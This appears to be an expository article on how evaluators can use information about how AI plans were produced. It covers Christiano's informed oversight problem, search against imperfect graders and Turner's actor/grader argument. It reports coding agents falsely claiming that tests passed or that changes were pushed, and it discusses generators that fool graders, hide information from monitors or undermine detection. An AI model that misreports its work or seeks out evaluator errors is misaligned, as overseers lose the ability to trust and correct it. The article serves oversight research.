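# Judging AI plans with and without knowledge of how they were produced

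## What an evaluator can know about where a plan came from

AI systems increasingly draft plans that a person or another AI system has to approve, such as a schedule for moving a database, a change to a program, or a course of treatment. The approver can judge a plan from its text alone or also consider how it was produced. AI safety researchers want to know when this extra knowledge helps approvers catch bad plans.

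Suppose a company wants to move its customer database to a new host over one weekend. A reviewer will accept any plan that passes a twelve-item checklist, with items including a rollback step, a named person in charge and a test of the backup. Two AI systems submit identical plans. The first system worked from the brief. It looked up the size of the database, estimated that copying it would take nine hours, and set hour fourteen as the last moment to turn back, so that the old host could be running again by Monday morning. The second system wrote four hundred variants, ran each against the checklist and submitted the first that passed all twelve items. Its plan has the hour-fourteen deadline because variants without a deadline failed.

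The two plans have the same text, so they will succeed or fail together, but a reviewer can infer different things from their full scores. A system that worked from the brief has probably also considered matters that the checklist leaves out, whereas a full score from a system that searched for one is evidence of little beyond the twelve items. This difference matters because reviewers usually can't check everything. A reviewer who could verify every line, including hour fourteen, would not need to know how the plan was produced.

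The generator is the system that produces a plan, answer or action, and the evaluator is the person or AI system that judges it (research papers also use overseer, monitor, grader and judge). Output-only evaluation means judging a plan using only its content and the task. Origin information is anything the evaluator knows about how the generator produced the plan. A suspicious origin is a way of producing a plan that gives reason to distrust it even if its content looks good. Searching for whatever satisfies the evaluator is one example, because it tends to find evaluator-fooling plans, which score well only because of an error in the evaluation. Copying is another, and it is the basis of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's plagiarism example.

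The nearest established term is provenance. W3C, the consortium that sets standards for the web, defines it in *PROV-Overview* (2013) as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data or thing". Its *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart and traces the chart back to a government dataset, a list of regions, the step that combined them and the man who performed it. The primer also notes that an image's size is a fact about the image but not part of its provenance. Similarly, a plan's length and polish are part of its content, which an output-only evaluator already has.

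### Kinds of origin information

Six kinds come up in the research, and an evaluator rarely has all of them.

- The number of candidates and the selection rule. In the database case these are four hundred variants and "hand in the first full score".
- The reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards its answer, also known as its chain of thought. The nine-hour estimate would probably appear here if the system made one.
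- The activity log, a record that the surrounding software makes of what the generator read, ran and sent. It would show whether the system ever opened the file that gives the size of the database, though not what the system made of the figure.
- Internal computation, meaning the numerical activity inside the model as it writes. Researchers train small classifiers on this activity, or alter it and watch whether the output changes.
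- Training history: what data the developers used and what they rewarded. Some developers reward only the result, while others also reward the steps taken, a practice known as process supervision.
- The identity of the generator, down to the version and the operator, which lets an evaluator look up how earlier plans from the same source turned out.

Reasoning needs a finer division, because it reaches evaluators in several forms. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, sort what an evaluator may see into four access tiers, ordered by closeness to the model's computation:

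1. Internal computation: the activations themselves and the causal pathways through them.
2. The raw reasoning trace, as the model wrote it before its final answer.
3. A processed trace, such as a summary that the provider releases in place of the raw text.
4. A user-facing explanation, written for an interface or a report.

Each step down the list can lose information or add distortion. A provider that summarises a raw trace may cut the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that an evaluator would use to gauge the model's confidence, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. An explanation for users may depart further from the trace, aiming for clarity or persuasion. The provider largely decides which tier an outsider gets. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* states that users see only summaries of the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini,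 two of the company's earlier reasoning models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks those who host its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, to return the raw trace by default.

An evaluator who reads only a model's visible answer can often miss what influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied open-weight models that were given a misleading hint along with a question. Such an evaluator would have missed the hint's influence in 55.4% of the cases where the raw trace acknowledged it.

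### Records and presented accounts

The generator writes most of the material an evaluator receives, but not the activity log. A presented account is a description of the process written for the evaluator, and it may be incomplete or false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how far such accounts differed from the logs in 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands on their own. The software around each agent logged every action, and the agent wrote a report on its work at the end.

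A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is harmless, since a report shouldn't be as long as the log, but several claims had no support in the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another said it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no such command. Reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a thin report was not a useful sign of a bad session.

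The reports also leaned in a particular direction. Where an agent had kept to the plan it announced at the start, its report followed what it did. Where it had departed from the plan, the order of events in the report moved back towards the abandoned plan. A report that matches the announced plan therefore does not by itself show that the agent carried the plan out; to find that out, an evaluator needs the log. (The sessions come from coding alone, and one product, Claude Code, accounts for 83% of them.)

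Agents' reports can also be outright false. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes an agent that reported a suspect file had never run, when independent logs showed 19 runs.

A log shows that the agent ran a command, but only sometimes whether the bug is gone, and it doesn't give the agent's reasons. The raw reasoning trace does contain reasons, but the generator wrote it, so it is a kind of testimony, even if it wasn't written for an evaluator. A provider's summary or a closing explanation is even more like testimony. Evaluators should ask who or what produced a piece of origin information before they consider its content.

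### Rejecting more and detecting better

Determining whether origin information improves an evaluator's judgement requires a way to measure that judgement. Suppose an evaluator reviews 1,000 plans, of which 50 are bad, and rejects 40 of the bad plans and 95 of the 950 good ones. Its hit rate, the share of bad plans rejected, is 80%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of good plans wrongly rejected, is 10%. Yet only 40 of the 135 rejected plans, about 30%, were bad. Because bad plans are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate produces more wrong rejections than right ones.

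Plain accuracy is no better a measure. This evaluator is right about 895 plans, while one that accepted every plan would be right about 950 despite letting through all the bad ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for the study of perception, replaces accuracy with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well an evaluator tells bad plans from good ones. In the standard model, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets it out, good and bad cases form two bell curves of equal width along a scale of apparent badness, and sensitivity is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The criterion is the point on that scale beyond which the evaluator rejects. Both follow from the two rates:

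d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate to a position on the normal curve, d′ is sensitivity and c is the criterion. A negative c means that the evaluator leans towards rejecting plans. Some studies use the opposite convention. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, counts accepting correct advice as a hit. For the evaluator above, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and c is 0.22. The table compares this evaluator with three others that judge the same 1,000 plans.

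| Evaluator | Bad plans rejected (of 50) | Good plans rejected (of 950) | Share of rejections that are right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator above | 40 | 95 | 30% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Same sensitivity, quicker to reject | 47 | 271 | 15% | 2.12 | −0.49 |
| Higher sensitivity | 47 | 95 | 33% | 2.84 | −0.14 |
| Rejects four plans in five at random | 40 | 760 | 5% | 0 | −0.84 |

The quicker rejecter catches seven more bad plans than the original evaluator but also rejects 176 more good ones. That may be worth it if accepting a bad plan does 25 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, but the quicker rejecter is no better than the original evaluator at telling good plans from bad. The random rejecter cannot tell them apart at all, though it has the same hit rate as the original evaluator. If a study reports only how many bad plans an evaluator caught with and without origin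 information, readers cannot distinguish these cases.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models review restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke exactly one of the user's requirements. Some recommendations came with no account of how the assistant had reached them. Others came with accounts of varying thoroughness, the most thorough of which claimed, falsely for the bad recommendations, to have double-checked the requirement in question. All the accounts were made from templates and described work that hadn't been done. When the customer reviews weren't labeled by restaurant, going from no account to a detailed one raised the false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%. The hit rate was already 99%, so it could hardly rise. The criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.59, meaning the models were readier to report an error. Their ability to tell good recommendations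 from bad, measured by d′, rose slightly from 2.42 to 2.66, but that rise rests on very few missed errors. The researchers calculated that the stricter judging is worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. The review that exposed the error was always on the screen, so the experiment doesn't show how a thorough-looking account affects judgments when the error is hard to find.

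Knowing where plans came from can make an evaluator more accurate, not just stricter, if origin varies from plan to plan and is correlated with quality. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 plans came from a search against the checklist, and that 40 of the 50 bad plans are among them. Even if the evaluator is no better at telling good plans from bad within each group (d′ is still 2.12), it can now be strict with the 200 and lenient with the 800. If it sets its criterion to catch 94% of the bad plans in the searched group and half of those in the rest, it rejects about 43 bad plans and 59 good ones, compared with 40 and 95 before. If 5% of the plans in each group were bad, knowing the group would not help, and the evaluator would have no reason to be stricter with the searched plans.

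### Is it in the record, and can the evaluator use it?

That calculation assumes that the evaluator learns the true origin of each plan and responds to it sensibly. Either assumption can fail on its own. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats human monitoring of AI systems as a signal-detection task and names three preconditions for success: the relevant cues are available, the overseer notices them, and the overseer interprets them correctly. The first depends on what the record contains, and the other two depend on the evaluator. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction mathematically, between the best possible reader of a reasoning trace and actual readers.

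Sometimes the record doesn't mention something that influenced the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found that in 11.8% of the cases where a misleading hint had swayed the model, neither the raw trace nor the answer acknowledged the hint. Reading the same text more carefully would not have revealed an admission.

In other cases the evaluator has the information but uses it poorly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked an AI model to decide whether the session log supported the claims in an agent's report, and then judged a sample of 99 claims by hand. The model rated 67% of the sample as supported, compared with 36% in the human coding.

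Li and colleagues gave a jury of three AI models even more help in judging another model's analyses of security flaws in code. For each analysis, the jury had the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer. It assigned the right grade in 42% of cases for the main model under test, while marking every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Two people grading from the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was not hopeless, and it would be a mistake to blame the trace for the jury's failure. The jurors were GPT-5.4 and two weaker models, and Li and colleagues expect newer systems to judge better.

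The opposite mistake is to credit the trace with a success it did not produce. In another of their experiments, an AI monitor had to spot the cases in which a false appeal to authority had changed a model's answer. Given the trace and the correct answer, it got all 22 cases right, but so did a rule based only on the final answer. To show that origin information helps, a study therefore has to evaluate the same cases from the output alone as well.

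## The informed oversight problem and its plagiarism example

An evaluator that is more capable than the generator might seem to have no use for origin information, since it could find the flaws in a plan by itself. Paul Christiano argued against this in a 2016 blog post, *The informed oversight problem*. His setting is reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by scoring what it does and adjusting it towards whatever scores well. Two agents, A and B, go through the same three steps again and again:

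1. A receives an input x and produces an output y.
2. B looks at x and y and gives y a score.
3. A receives the score as its reward, and training adjusts A to earn more.

A is the generator and B is the evaluator. B wants A to maximize some goal U(x, y), which represents how good the output really is. Christiano assumes that B is more capable than A because in iterated amplification, the training method he had in mind, B would be a person helped by many copies of an earlier version of A.

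B's score is only an estimate of U. According to *Informed oversight*, an article in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, this estimate must be efficient relative to A, meaning roughly that A can't predict where B will score too high. If A can predict this, training pushes A towards those outputs. Even a more capable B may not meet the condition, because A may have a thought while producing y that B never has. In Arbital's simplest example, A solves a sudoku that has many solutions and hands in part of its solution, and B has to judge whether that part can be completed. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds won't fit the part A handed in.

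### The plagiarism example

Christiano's main example is a system that has to produce original work. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, William Saunders's response to Christiano's post, describes the work as a critical analysis of some topic. A may use a library for research but mustn't copy from it, and the library is so large that B can look at only a small fraction of it before scoring the work.

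Suppose the library has a million books. A rewords a chapter from one of them and hands it in as its essay. The chapter was good, so the essay is too, and B gives it a high score. B may be a far better critic than A, and it would recognise the copying in minutes with the two texts side by side, but it has no way to tell which book to open. If B has time to compare each essay with a thousand books picked at random, it will find the source of one copied essay in a thousand.

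B lacks only one fact, the title of the book, which A learned while writing the essay. A teacher marking essays can be in the same position as B. During training, each high score for a copied essay makes A more likely to copy again, so B's feedback can train A to plagiarise habitually, even though B would mark down any copied essay it recognised.

Asking A for proof would solve the sudoku case but not the plagiarism case. A can show the rest of its sudoku solution, but it can't show that an essay is original without going through the whole library. Showing that the essay is copied takes only one title. Arbital has a similar example with pictures of cats, some of which carry a hidden message. B can't tell which ones do, so it has to give them all the same score. It then either rewards pictures with messages or fails to reward pictures without them. In an unsigned comment on the article, someone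 distinguishes two kinds of task. In the first, a good output has a short proof that it is good, and B can easily give A a reason to provide it. In the second, the only short proofs show that a bad output is bad, so B needs A to provide evidence against itself.

### The oracle model

Christiano also reduced the problem to a toy model in which one can count the work that A and B do. Both can consult an oracle O, a function that turns any string of bits into another string. The result looks random but is always the same for the same input. Anyone can compute O forwards. To find an input that gives a particular result, one has to try inputs one after another. The outputs that B wants to rule out have the form

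y = O(zxx)

where x is the task, z is any string that A chooses, and zxx is z followed by two copies of x.

To make the example concrete, suppose that z is 128 bits long, y is 256 bits long, and about one in a million random strings passes B's test. A is meant to try one string after another and hand in the first that passes. But every string of the form O(zxx) also passes, even though B considers such strings worthless. Once A has learned this, it can pick any z, query the oracle once and hand in the answer.

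B can't tell the two cases apart by examining y, which passes the test and looks random either way. B would have to find z to expose the shortcut, and there are 2^128 possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Even if B makes a billion queries and A makes only one, B's chance of finding z is about 3 in 10^30.

Now B gets a list of everything that A sent to the oracle. If A took the shortcut, the list contains an entry that ends in x written twice. B sends that entry to the oracle, gets y back and has its proof after one query. If A searched as intended, no entry on the list will give B this proof. The list is valuable because B only has to confirm z instead of searching for it.

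However, the model makes B's task easier in three ways. B sees a complete log of A's activity rather than A's own account of its queries, B knows in advance what a bad query looks like, and A has to consult the oracle while the log is running. If A had memorised a few thousand strings of the form O(zxx) during training, it could submit one without making a query, and the log would contain no bad queries. Language models get most of their knowledge from training, so a log of what a model read and ran for one task omits much of what went into its answer.

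### Christiano's attempted remedies

The first remedy is to let B read A's computation, which must contain whatever A knows about y. This is easy in the oracle model, where the computation that matters is a list of queries. In a neural network, the computation is a vast number of arithmetical operations, none of them labelled to show which book A copied. Arbital's article makes the same objection: B would have to understand how A's thinking is organised, and a method that assumes little about that would be better.

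Developers could train a second model to read A's computation and explain it to B, but B would have to score the explanations. B could reward a useful explanation, but it couldn't penalise one for omitting the book A copied, because B has no information that there was a book. B would therefore have the same difficulty with the explainer as it had with A.

The third remedy has A write its own explanation and rewards it for both:

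reward = B's score + w × informativeness of the explanation

Here w is a weight that B sets. If w is small, A loses a high score by admitting the source and gains little for it, so A hides the source. If w is large, A does best when it has plenty to reveal. An essay pieced together from other people's books, with every borrowing listed, gives B more information than an original essay with nothing to disclose, so A produces derivative work and documents it well. Saunders describes the same two outcomes in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, with A either withholding its explanations or picking actions because they are easy to explain well.

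Sometimes no value of the weight w makes writing an original essay A's best option. Suppose an original essay scores 8 and A has nothing to disclose about it, while a copied essay scores 9 if A hides the source and 2 if A reveals it. If the disclosure counts as 5 units of information, revealing the source brings A's total reward for copying to 2 + 5w. A then gets the most reward by copying and hiding the source when w is below 1.4, and by copying and revealing it when w is above 1.4. With other numbers, there is a range of weights that makes original work the best option, but B would need to know the numbers to find it.

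Christiano's fourth remedy changes how A learns from the two rewards. The gradient of a reward is the set of directions in which to adjust a network's parameters to raise that reward. A's answer and its explanation can have separate gradients, so that the part of A that answers learns only from B's score and the part that explains learns only from the reward for informativeness. Training then doesn't reward the explaining part for protecting the score, or the answering part for copying just to give A something to confess. But the answering part still scores higher whenever B misses a fault, so training will favour answers produced in ways the explaining part can't follow, even if A has no plan to deceive.

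*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* tries to solve the problem without explanations. Many different outputs may earn B's top score, so A could settle on bad ones. The paper therefore proposes rewarding A for variety, measured by entropy, as well as for high scores. A's best policy is then to spread its choices across all the outputs that score well, and bad outputs should appear only in proportion to their share of these.

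Christiano replied that in the oracle model A might output O(zxx) with a new random z each time. In the version above, that gives about 2^128 different outputs, all worthless. An honest search would produce even more varied outputs, but a model that estimates variety from the outputs can't detect the difference, for the same reason that B can't. Bad plans may also outnumber good ones. Christiano pointed out that a good plan can be tightly constrained, while a plan with a subtle bug in one step can vary freely in all its other steps.

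The discussion then turned to a variant in which A would compute only by reversible steps, so that anyone could reconstruct the whole computation from the output. B would then have complete information about the output's origin without any extra work. Christiano suspected that this variant avoided the hard cases, because it restricts A to computations that can already be reconstructed from their results.

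### Punishing rare detections

In Saunders's first proposal, B compares the essay with a random selection of books. B will miss most cheating this way, so when it does find the source, it imposes a penalty large enough to make up for the times it doesn't. The principle comes from Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must be more severe the less certain it is. If copying gains A one point and B detects it once in a thousand times, any penalty above 1,000 points means that A loses points on average by copying.

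That figure depends on an assumption that Saunders makes about actions A knows to be safe, namely that B never flags them. Dropping it changes the result. Let g be A's gain from cheating, p the probability that B flags a cheating output, f the probability that B flags an honest one, L the penalty, and h the reward for honest work. In signal-detection terms, p is B's hit rate and f its false-alarm rate. On average A earns

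honest: h − fL

cheating: h + g − pL

Honesty pays better if h − fL > h + g − pL. The h cancels, which leaves (p − f)L > g. As long as p is greater than f, A does better by being honest only if

L > g/(p − f)

If p is no greater than f, no penalty makes honesty pay.

In the library example, a false alarm occurs when B mistakes a chance resemblance for copying. An honest essay on *Hamlet* may well resemble one of the million books, and B may be unable to tell that this double is not a source. Suppose that when a double exists, B is as likely to find it among its thousand random books as it is to find a real source. If 10% of honest essays have a double, f is 10% of p, and if 90% have one, f is 90% of p. The table uses g = 1 and p = 0.001.

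| Honest essays with a double in the library | f | L must exceed | Average penalty per honest essay at that L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.0001 | 1,111 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.0005 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.0009 | 10,000 | 9 |
| All | 0.001 | No penalty works | – |

When 90% of honest essays have a double, an honest A loses an average of nine points per essay to the penalty that deters copying, nine times what it could have gained by copying. Unless an honest essay earns more than nine points, A would do better to hand in nothing. B's sensitivity (d′) is then about 0.03, hardly better than guessing, and a larger penalty doesn't improve it. Because the rates p and f are so close, B would need roughly 760,000 essays it knew to be copied, and as many it knew to be honest, to be about 95% confident that p is greater than f.

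Origin information helps by separating the rates at which B flags copied and honest essays. Suppose B has a log of the books A opened and compares the essay with them. B might then flag 90% of copied essays and 10% of honest ones. The flagged honest essays would be those that came to resemble a book A had consulted. A penalty of 1.25 points is now enough, and it lowers an honest A's score by an average of an eighth of a point per essay.

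The oracle model has the opposite weakness. False alarms are almost impossible, because y either equals O(zxx) or doesn't, but so is detection. If B tries one random z per output, the penalty has to exceed 3.4 × 10^38 points, and B would almost certainly never impose it in any training run. A can't learn from experience to avoid a penalty it never receives. Saunders's proposal therefore assumes that A correctly models the reward rule and acts on that understanding, which is a strong assumption about a system that learns by trial and error.

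Saunders found another problem when A is unsure whether its work breaks the rule, for instance because it hasn't had time to read the whole library. A would then avoid Shakespeare, about whom so many people have written, and review an obscure blog post, even if B would value the Shakespeare essay more. A would also prefer work whose faults, if it had any, B would be least likely to detect. Because the penalty grows as detection becomes less likely, remote possibilities would strongly affect A's choices. Saunders proposes tying the penalty to the probability that the work is forbidden, but this requires B to know how likely it was to detect a violation. He calls this unrealistic and suggests using a low estimate of the probability of detection. This still deters A from knowingly copying, but leaves it somewhat too cautious.

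To extend the scheme beyond plagiarism, Saunders would have B inspect random locations in a record of A's memory and punish A if the contents show that the output is worse than it looked. A version of this could discourage a system from disabling its own off switch. B would examine the system's memory at a random moment for signs of such a plan, or of an attempt to hide one. For this to work, the system would have to start out safe and transparent, and any move away from that state would have to be detectable. Saunders also considers giving B random strings of text as possible advice about how A is deceiving it. Most would be gibberish, but he warns that some might convince B that every safe action is forbidden, which would be another source of false alarms.

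### Paying for each explanation once

In his second proposal, Saunders returns to explanations, but B now scores the output before reading the explanation, using everything it has learned from earlier ones. B then rewards A separately for whatever is new in the explanation.

Suppose A has found that B doesn't notice chapters translated from obscure foreign books. The first time A uses this trick, it gets a high score for the essay and a further reward for revealing the trick. The second time, B looks for translations, so the essay scores badly and the explanation earns nothing. A has no reason to save the trick for later, because training treats each essay as a separate episode and A pursues only the reward in the current one. Confessing no longer reduces A's reward, which removes the conflict that made the weighted reward fail.

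Software companies run similar schemes when they pay outsiders to report security flaws. B has to reward bad work once to learn about it, which is tolerable for an essay but not for a plan that someone will carry out immediately. The explanations must also apply to more than one case. An account of how A picks its sources could protect B against copying from thousands of books, whereas the title of one copied book protects B only against copying from that book.

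Saunders lists several weaknesses. A earns the reward for each kind of explanation only once, so the training signal is sparse. Explaining a trick may be harder than performing it, so for a time A may deceive B without yet being able to explain how, and B would have no way to detect it. Some deceptive outputs may also have no explanation that applies to other cases.

Saunders, in *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, sketches an experiment that would produce the problem on a small scale. A receives a batch of records and must censor them so that they stay close to the originals but don't reveal one sensitive attribute. B gets the censored records, along with the true attribute for half of them, and tries to predict it for the other half. A's reward rises as B's predictions get worse, but A is also rewarded for hiding the attribute in the records so that its own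 decoding network can still recover it. That network is the origin information B lacks. If B could run it, B could measure exactly how much A had hidden. Saunders expected A to find a code that it could read easily and B couldn't, but he gave no results.

### Knowing everything the agent knows

Christiano later described the goal more generally: B should be able to work out everything A knows about how good a proposed action is. His example was a system that defends a computer network and is rewarded when the owner sees no sign of an attack. The system looks for actions that will lead the owner to conclude there was no attack, and one of them is to undermine the owner's ability to detect attacks. Letting the owner see all the traffic helps little, because a sequence of bits can look innocuous and still cause great damage. The owner has a complete record but can't interpret it, whereas in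 the library example B would understand the source at once if it had the title.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes on AI alignment, questioned whether this was a real problem, since B could give a low score to any action whose rationale it didn't understand. Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that B would rule out all of them. Elsewhere he gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and give up many things the AI could do for them. He also doubted that B could apply such a rule, since every action has some consequences that B understands and many that it doesn't.

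Dai then asked why A couldn't give B the rationale as a hint. Christiano objected that B sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, and A might have to argue against its own proposal to provide one. He added that A may have learned complicated regularities from its training data that no hint would convey. B could look at the same data, but Christiano saw no guarantee that it would learn everything A had learned.

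Dai also worried that informed oversight would take too many resources. If B has to know everything that A knows, informed oversight starts to resemble reverse-engineering a trained network by hand, and developers who skipped it would get ahead of those who didn't. Christiano replied that B needs to know which facts the model has learned, which is less than a full understanding of how the model works. The exchange didn't settle the empirical question of whether even this would take too many resources.

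Dai also proposed that B ask itself how much it would approve of the action if it had thought of the action itself. Christiano didn't think this would work, because people who devise a sophisticated plan normally understand why it works, whereas B lacks that understanding when it receives the same plan from A. He allowed that people sometimes find a good plan without understanding why it works, either by luck or by running a very powerful search, but he considered such a search dangerous for the same reason as A.

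Dai wasn't convinced that people are so different. He imagined trying many ways of protecting his network while relying on an imperfect detector of attacks. One method might happen to make the detector miss an attack, and he would then use that method more because it seemed to work, fooling himself without a second agent being involved.

In a separate discussion Dai applied the same thought to training. Because training reinforces whatever scores well, A may come to follow a line of thought that has nothing to do with B but happens to trigger a flaw in B's evaluation. In that case A doesn't know that its output is bad, so B could learn everything A knows and still not find out. One reply was that B would also need the training history, to see how each part of the model came about. B could then go back to the last version in which it found nothing wrong and retrain from there. Dai asked how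 B would recognise every kind of attack in that history without raising too many false alarms for the method to be practical, and the reply was that this was still an open question.

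## What it means that a plan was found by searching for a high score

The feedback loop that worried Dai doesn't require training. A generator that writes many plans and submits the one with the highest score can find a plan that fools the evaluator in an afternoon, without any intention to deceive. Choosing the highest score favours plans the evaluator mistakenly overrates as well as good plans.

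### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), an article about decision analysis. Suppose a manager compares several projects by estimating what each is worth. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors for any given project average zero. The project with the highest estimate will still, on average, be worth less than its estimate, because an overestimate makes a project more likely to come first.

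If every project is worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate overstates its project's value by an average of 0.85 when there are three estimates, 1.54 when there are ten and 2.51 when there are a hundred.

Plans usually differ in quality, so a search does find better ones. If quality and the evaluator's error both average zero with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring plan out of a hundred has an average score of about 3.55 and an average quality of about 1.77. It is much better than a random plan, but its quality is on average only half its score.

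Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the score as evidence and combine it with what the evaluator believed beforehand. For bell-shaped quality and error, the expected quality q of a plan with score s is

E[q | s] = s × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

In this example the evaluator should halve every score. If it does, the chosen plan will on average be as good as the evaluator expects, no matter how many plans it scored.

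### When the number of tries matters

An evaluator that makes this correction and sees the full score learns nothing more from the number of plans tried. Say it sees a score of 3.55 and expects a quality of 1.77. It then finds out that the generator wrote 99 other plans, all with lower scores. Those scores are evidence about the other 99 plans. If the generator drew all the plans independently, they are no evidence about this one:

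P(q | s, best of n) = P(q | s)

The result depends on the evaluator having a correct prior, meaning it already knows how good this generator's plans tend to be. The reviewer in the database example didn't know this, so they would learn from the count of four hundred variants how rarely the second system's plans pass.

The evaluator often sees only that a plan passed, and then the search can matter a lot. Suppose one plan in 10,000 fools the evaluator and always passes, and 1% of the rest pass without fooling it. Three generators submit plans to this evaluator.

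- One submits a plan at random. Out of a million such plans, 100 are fooling plans and 9,999 others pass, so a plan that passes is a fooling one about 1% of the time.
- Another writes 10,000 plans and submits the best on a finer score, such as a mark out of 100, on which fooling plans come top. The evaluator sees only "pass". If the batch contains even one fooling plan, that is what the generator submits. The chance that it contains none is 0.9999^10,000, or 37%, so the submitted plan is a fooling one 63% of the time.
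- The last has a model of the evaluator and uses it to write plans, with the result that one proposal in ten is a fooling one. Out of 1,000 proposals, 100 are fooling plans and 9 others pass. A plan that passes is a fooling one 92% of the time.

The evaluator sees the same word in every case. The next table shows how the risk from picking the highest-scoring plan grows with the number of plans tried.

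| Plans tried | Chance that the best one is a fooling plan, if it passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% |

If accepting a good plan gains 1 point and accepting a fooling plan loses 10, the evaluator should accept a passing plan only when the chance that it is a fooling plan is below one in eleven. It should therefore accept the best of 500 plans and reject the best of 2,000, with the cutoff at about 950. If the evaluator didn't know how many plans were searched, it would have to treat both the same way.

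The number of plans tried is useful only together with the rule for selecting one. A generator that submits the first plan to pass will submit a fooling plan 1% of the time, however many tries it needed. If the best honest plans outscore the fooling ones on the finer scale, picking the top plan from a large batch makes a fooling plan less likely.

An evaluator who sees a plan's full score doesn't need to know how many plans the generator considered, but still needs to know whether the generator aimed at the evaluator's weaknesses. Suppose every fooling plan scores 100 out of 100, as does one in 10,000 of the other plans. If one proposal in 10,000 is a fooling plan, a plan that scores 100 has about a 50% chance of being one, whether the generator wrote only that plan or chose the best of 10,000 and broke ties at random. If aiming at the evaluator's weaknesses raises the share of fooling plans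 to one in ten, that chance rises to 99.9%.

Many real searches fall between blind and fully aimed. The generator revises its best plan so far, gets a new score and revises again. Each score gives it some information about what the evaluator rewards, so a handful of revisions may find a scoring error that blind search would need thousands of tries to reach. An evaluator told that a plan took only five drafts should not treat that as a reason to trust the score until it knows what guided the revisions.

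### Turner's argument about agents that aim at the score

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that some proposed designs would make an AI search for its evaluator's errors. In these designs, an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds. They build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will yield, and train the actor to aim only for plans that the grader scores highly. If the training works, the actor will reject a plan that would yield a thousand diamonds in favor of one that would yield none but leads the grader to predict a million.

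Turner compared this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school and can choose what he cares about. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. The second option would give him a reason to look for ways to mislead her into thinking he works hard. A boy who cares about working hard may still misjudge how hard he is working, but he has no reason to look for ways to do so.

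The argument is about what the agent aims at. Turner distinguished it from the claim that rewarding a system during training makes it aim at reward, which isn't necessarily true. The argument also doesn't require the actor to tamper with a physical grader. For example, if the score were the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while, the actor could still look for plans Einstein would overrate.

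Turner was about 95% confident that developers won't train a grader that is secure against an actor of the same intelligence, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the grader is somewhat smarter. Both figures are personal judgements, not experimental results. He was less worried about an actor with only a few possible actions, but thought that three paragraphs of English already left enough room for seriously misleading proposals. He granted that a grader is safe if it gives full marks to one plan written out in advance and zero to everything else. Such a grader is useful only where people could have specified the plan themselves.

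One commenter asked why designers couldn't describe the misleading plans, forbid them and let the actor search the rest. Turner saw no reason to think such a description exists, because whatever produces a plan to fool the grader would also try to get it past the rule. He added that alignment researchers had failed to find one in more than ten years. The commenter replied that very few people had tried.

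The earlier figures show when a rule of this kind would help. Suppose it blocks 99% of fooling plans and no honest ones. Against a generator that picks the best of 10,000 plans without regard to the rule, it cuts the share of fooling plans from 63% to about 1%. But a generator that models both the rule and the evaluator can concentrate on the 1% of fooling plans that the rule misses. If one in ten of its proposals is such a plan, the share is back up to 92%. The rule still makes the generator's task harder, but how much harder is an empirical question that Turner's argument doesn't settle.

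### Replies to Turner

In the discussion, Charles Foster developed Turner's argument by noting that an agent scoring every possible plan considers what would happen if it carried out each one, but not what would happen if it chose plans this way. If it considered that too, it would predict that the method ends in a plan that fools its own grader, and it would drop the method.

Turner agreed and referred other readers to Foster's comment. He added that an agent searching through all plans works against itself, because it spends effort finding misleading plans and must also spend effort defending its judgement against them. A sensible agent would leave large parts of the space of plans unexplored.

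Wei Dai objected that such an agent would still pick the best of the plans it considered. People consider few plans, yet they regularly fall for scams or invent cults and crazy ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, with as many chances to go wrong. Turner answered that in most of these cases other people had shaped ideas to win over their victims, but he accepted that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had assumed.

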